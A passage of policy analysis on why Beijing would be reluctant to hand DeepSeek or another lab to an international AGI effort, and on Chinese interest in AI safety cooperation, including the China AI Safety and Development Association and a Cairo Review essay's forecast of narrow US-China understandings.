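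Beijing has little reason to hand over a lab, whether its leaders badly want their own AGI or care mainly about growth. If they want AGI, they would keep their best researchers at home, and if they care mainly about growth, they would have little reason to disrupt their most successful AI companies. The best argument for joining is that China has far less computing power than the United States. If Chinese leaders became convinced that American labs were about to build AGI, they might give up DeepSeek's independence in exchange for a share of the result, although Washington would then have less reason to offer them one.

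Chinese experts have shown more interest in cooperating on safety. In February 2025, leading researchers launched the China AI Safety and Development Association with government support, and it proposed international cooperation to prevent serious AI risks. The Cairo Review essay predicts that the official talks between Washington and Beijing will produce at most narrow understandings on catastrophic risks, incident reporting, and threats from criminals and terrorists, while both countries keep competing to build the best models.
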